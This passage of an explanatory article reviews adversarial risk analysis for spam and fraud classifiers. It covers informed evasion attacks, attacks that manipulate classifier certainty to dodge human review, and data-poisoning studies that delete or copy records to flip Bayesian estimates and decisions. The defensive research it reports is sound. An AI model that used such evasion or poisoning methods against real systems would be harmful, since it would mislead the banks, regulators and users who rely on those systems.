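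The last three rows show why testing one change at a time isn't enough. A fraudster who could make payments low but still thought that medium ones usually passed would have no reason to make the bigger change. Knowing the rule wouldn't help him either if he couldn't get payments below medium. If he knows the rule and can make payments low, he gets 80% of his frauds through. After testing single changes, the analyst should therefore test combinations that could plausibly occur together.

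The false positive rate is 20% in every row because the fraudster doesn't alter honest payments. To see how this rate can change, the analyst has to keep the fraudster fixed and change the bank's assumptions. If the bank wrongly assumed that a success was worth 20 to him, it would forecast 87% and block only medium payments. Its false positive rate would fall to 15%, but its false negative rate would rise from 10% to 33%.

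### Spammers with unexpected beliefs

In their 2019 paper, Naveiro and colleagues tested the effect of one kind of error, misjudging how likely the spammer thinks he is to be caught. They consider this belief the hardest input to assess. ACRA centres it on r, its own probability that the message is spam. In the test, the researchers drew the spammer's belief from a beta distribution with the same centre and a variance of k_A times the permitted maximum, Δ. With a larger k_A, his belief tends to differ more from what the filter expects. ACRA's uncertainty about the belief had variance kΔ, and the researchers tried many combinations of k and k_A.

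They compared ACRA with what they call the game-theoretic solution, a filter that treats the spammer's belief as known and equal to r. When the spammer's belief was close to r, the game-theoretic filter and ACRA with a small k were about equally accurate, while ACRA with a large k did worse because it overestimated the uncertainty about that belief. When the belief was far from r, the game-theoretic filter lost accuracy and ACRA held up better. ACRA's accuracy stayed above 0.89 for every combination and was always higher than that of naive Bayes.

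The earlier example of a spammer who can add either a common word or a rare one, found in only 0.5% of spam, helps explain the advantage. A filter that puts all its probability on the common word accepts the message if he adds the rare one instead. ACRA multiplies its probability that he will add the rare word by 199, because so little ordinary spam contains that word. Under the 0-1 utility, a probability of only 0.6% is enough for ACRA to block the message.

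Since ACRA also assumes beta distributions, Naveiro and colleagues ran a second test that might be fairer to the competing method. They added a number drawn uniformly between −k_A and k_A to the assumed belief. ACRA was again more robust, and its accuracy stayed above 0.87.

The second test is harsher for blatant spam. At r = 0.99, the beta distribution allows a standard deviation of at most 0.01, while a uniform error with k_A = 0.1 has one of about 0.06. The uniform error can also push the spammer's "probability" of being blocked above 1. It is unclear from the paper how the experiment treated such values, or whether each version of a message got its own error. If all versions shared the same error, the spammer would still rank the words in the same order, and only his willingness to add a word would change.

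In both tests, the errors are centred on the value that ACRA assumes, but real spammers may be wrong in a consistent direction. For example, a spammer who thinks the filter does not account for him would use the naive Bayes probability, which is lower than r and can rank the words differently.

The tests also leave the spammer's gains, costs and liking for risk unchanged, and he still adds at most one word. A filter designed for one added word could perform poorly against a spammer who adds two. If each word appears in 1% of spam, undoing one addition can multiply the odds of spam by at most 99, or 198 when the filter sums the possibilities that either word was added. Undoing both together can multiply them by up to 9,801. The paper tests two-word attacks, but not against a filter designed for only one added word.

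The fixed-belief filter also represents game theory poorly. Under real common knowledge, the spammer would know whether the filter would block his message, so his belief would be 0 or 1 instead of r. The fixed-belief filter is ACRA with one source of uncertainty removed. The comparison is good evidence for keeping that uncertainty in the model, but it doesn't show how ACRA would compare with an equilibrium strategy or a worst-case defence.

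### Attackers who know the defence

Neither the spam experiments with ACRA nor the malware experiment with AB-ACRA included an attacker who knew the finished defence and optimised against it. The 2025 tests on digits come closer, because their attacks use the weights of the defended networks.

Rios Insua and colleagues think attackers, except perhaps insiders, almost never have perfect knowledge. They still consider perfect knowledge a useful assumption when the defender moves first and the attacker has time to study the result. They also model an attacker who sees the defender's decision but not the private information behind it. This model fits many fraudsters, who can find out which payments pass but not what data the bank used. The bank then has to forecast what the fraudster would infer from its decisions.

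If a spammer can add only one word, it would be easy to test the filter against one who knows exactly how it works. The analyst would give him the finished filter and let him try every version of every spam message. On the computer assumed earlier, which evaluates a million attacks a second, this would take about three hours for a test set with 450 spam messages. The share of spam messages with at least one accepted version is the filter's false negative rate against an informed spammer. This rate can't be lower than the 17.7% in the main experiment, because he could always send the version that got through before.

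She could then limit the spammer to 10, 100 or 1,000 test messages to see how quickly he learns. Next she would let the filter update its forecast and run the test again. Because the two sides may keep cycling through the same strategies without settling, she should report the worst round as well as the last. The filter should also reuse the same random draws whenever it receives the same message. Otherwise the spammer could resend a borderline message until a lucky draw let it through.

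An informed attacker may also want to change how certain the classifier appears to be. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops attacks that push a single prediction towards a chosen value and others that reshape the whole distribution of predictions. The attacks need only samples from that distribution, so they can work against a Bayesian model even when its probabilities have no simple formula.

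The paper plots the damage against the strength of the attack, which is more useful to a defender than the result at a single strength. In its simplest example, an outcome depends on two features with coefficients of −1 and 2, and the attacker tries to move the prediction to 3. Changing the features by a distance ε can move the prediction by up to about 2.24ε. If the prediction starts at 0, the attacker needs a distance of about 1.34 to reach 3, so the model would look much safer in a test at 0.5 than in a test at 1.5.

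If a bank sends doubtful payments to human reviewers, a fraudster could attack the classifier's certainty. He could avoid review by making his payments look clearly legitimate, or overload the reviewers by making many payments look doubtful. Arce and colleagues tested a similar situation with equal numbers of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The attack made the system unsure about the digits and sure about the clothing, and the system then discarded the half of the images it was least sure about. On the remaining images, networks trained on a mixture of attacks or a learned attack were more accurate than the reactive defences at every attack strength. In the ordinary digit test, the reactive defences had done better under strong attacks.

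### When the training data are not clean

Like Naveiro and colleagues, Gallego and colleagues assume that the training data are clean. The invented bank example shows how much harm old evasions in the records can do.

Suppose the bank's records come from a period when fraudsters were already reducing two thirds of their high payments to medium. Out of 200 recorded frauds, about 47 are high and 133 medium. If the bank assumes these records show no evasion and applies its forecast of evasion to them, it expects only 16 high frauds, too few to justify blocking high payments. There are still 47, enough that the bank should block high payments. Counting the same evasion twice raises the false negative rate from 10% to 33% and the cost per payment from 0.236 to 0.280.

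Wrong labels can do similar damage. Suppose the records do predate the attack, but 58 of the 140 high frauds, or 0.6% of the bank's 10,000 records, are labelled honest because the victims never reported them. After applying its forecast, the bank again decides to accept high payments. A bank that ignored the fraudster would make the same mistake only if about 110 labels were wrong. The ARA bank is more sensitive to wrong labels because it already expects most high frauds to move elsewhere, which leaves high payments closer to the threshold.

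An attacker who can choose which records to corrupt needs to corrupt even fewer. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, studied an attacker who deletes or copies genuine records to pull a Bayesian analysis towards conclusions he has chosen. They limit the number of changes he can make, so that he can avoid detection. The analyst doesn't suspect him and has no model of what he might do.

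One test used data from a trial of small loans to 16,560 businesses in Mexico. The original analysis estimated an effect on profits of −4.71, with a 95% interval that included zero. After the attacker changed 20 records, or 0.12% of the data, the estimate was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker would probably have concluded that the loans raised profits. The effect of an extra room on Boston house prices was clearer and harder to hide, and the attacker had to change about 7% of the 404 records to reduce the estimate from 3.2 to 0.8.

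Removing duplicate records doesn't solve the problem, because some duplicates are genuine and the attacker can use only deletions. The attacker may not need to know everything about the analysis. In the housing example, Carreau and colleagues found that attacks under two different priors used similar records.

Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, let the attacker target a few chosen quantities instead of a complete set of beliefs. In a survey of soil pollution along the river Meuse, deleting 20 of the 152 sites reduced the estimated link between frequent flooding and zinc from 0.42 to 0.05, and the new 95% interval included zero.

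The same method can target a decision directly, because a Bayesian decision depends only on the expected utility of each option. In the paper's example, a regulator uses radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota to decide whether a new home needs protection. Protection costs 2,000, and the expected health cost without it is about 2,188, so the regulator should require it. The attacker deletes seven homes from the data, none in the new home's county. This lowers the expected health cost to 1,976, so the regulator no longer requires protection. Deleting homes in other counties changes the estimate because the model uses data from all counties to estimate radon levels in each one.

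The researchers chose this home because the decision was close. Their attacker also knows the data, the model and the regulator's utilities, and he can delete records from a public survey. A fraudster outside the bank would rarely have such access, but he can influence which frauds enter the records, for example by choosing victims who are unlikely to report the fraud, and an insider could do more.

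Existing Bayesian defences of this kind, including those of Gallego and colleagues and of Arce and colleagues, deal with evasion but not poisoning. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas see using their attacks as the opponent model in such a defence as a natural next step. Rios Insua and colleagues had already written down the general form, in which the defender averages over the possible original versions of both the training data and the new instance, but they worked it out only for evasion. The computation would be much harder than ACRA's because there are far more possible original data sets than possible original messages.

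In the meantime, a bank can use the poisoning methods to look for the smallest set of records whose removal would change one of its rules, and check those records first.

### Learning from repeated encounters

A bank meets the same kinds of fraudster repeatedly, so it can correct a poor forecast as evidence comes in. Rios Insua and colleagues describe a defender who starts with several models of her opponent and a probability for each. After every encounter, she gives more weight to the model that predicted the action she saw.

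One test of a simpler form of learning used the game of Chicken, in which each player prefers to stand firm while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way. When both players learned only from their own rewards, play did not settle down well. When one of them also tracked how often her opponent had chosen each action, she ended up with her preferred outcome, standing firm while he gave way. He still learned only from his own rewards and didn't model her, so he was an easier opponent than a professional fraud ring would be.

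For the invented bank, suppose the fraudster disguises either 30% or 90% of his high payments, and the bank considers both equally likely. Medium payments would make up 41% of all confirmed frauds in the first case and 83% in the second. Each confirmed medium fraud therefore roughly doubles the odds that he disguises 90%, while each confirmed high fraud divides them by seven. After three medium frauds the odds are about 8 to 1, and one high fraud then brings them back to almost even.

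This works only if the bank finds out which payments were fraudulent. If it blocks a payment and the customer never responds, it may not learn whether the payment was fraudulent. A bank that blocks all medium payments could then stop learning about the attack it is trying to forecast. The calculation also assumes that the fraudster's behaviour stays the same, so the bank has to give old cases less weight if he is learning too. A patient fraudster might send a few obvious frauds to make the bank think he had stopped disguising his frauds.

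Naveiro and colleagues list this kind of learning among the possible extensions of ACRA.

### Evidence from real fraud data

Fraud detection motivates the 2019 paper, but Naveiro and colleagues name it as an important area still to address. The experiments described earlier with ACRA, AB-ACRA and the 2025 defences used simulated attacks and no payment data, so they can't show whether real fraudsters choose their disguises as the model predicts. The tests of *SR-Fraud* on production payments involved real fraudsters, but that system doesn't model the fraudster's decision.

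A bank could test ARA on its own records by training the classifier on one year and testing it on the next, using only the fraud labels it had at the time. A random split, as in the spam experiments, would mix old and new behaviour and hide the problem the method is meant to solve. The bank should compare ARA with its existing classifier, retrained as often as the labels allow. It should also write down its forecast of the attacks before looking at the second year. If it predicted that two thirds of high frauds would become medium, it could check whether the mix of confirmed frauds had shifted by that much.

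Past records can't show how fraudsters would have reacted to a different classifier. To find out, the bank would have to use the new classifier on a random group of accounts and keep the old one for the rest. Fraudsters might move to the accounts with the old classifier, which would make the new one look better than it is, so the bank should also check whether fraud rises in those accounts.
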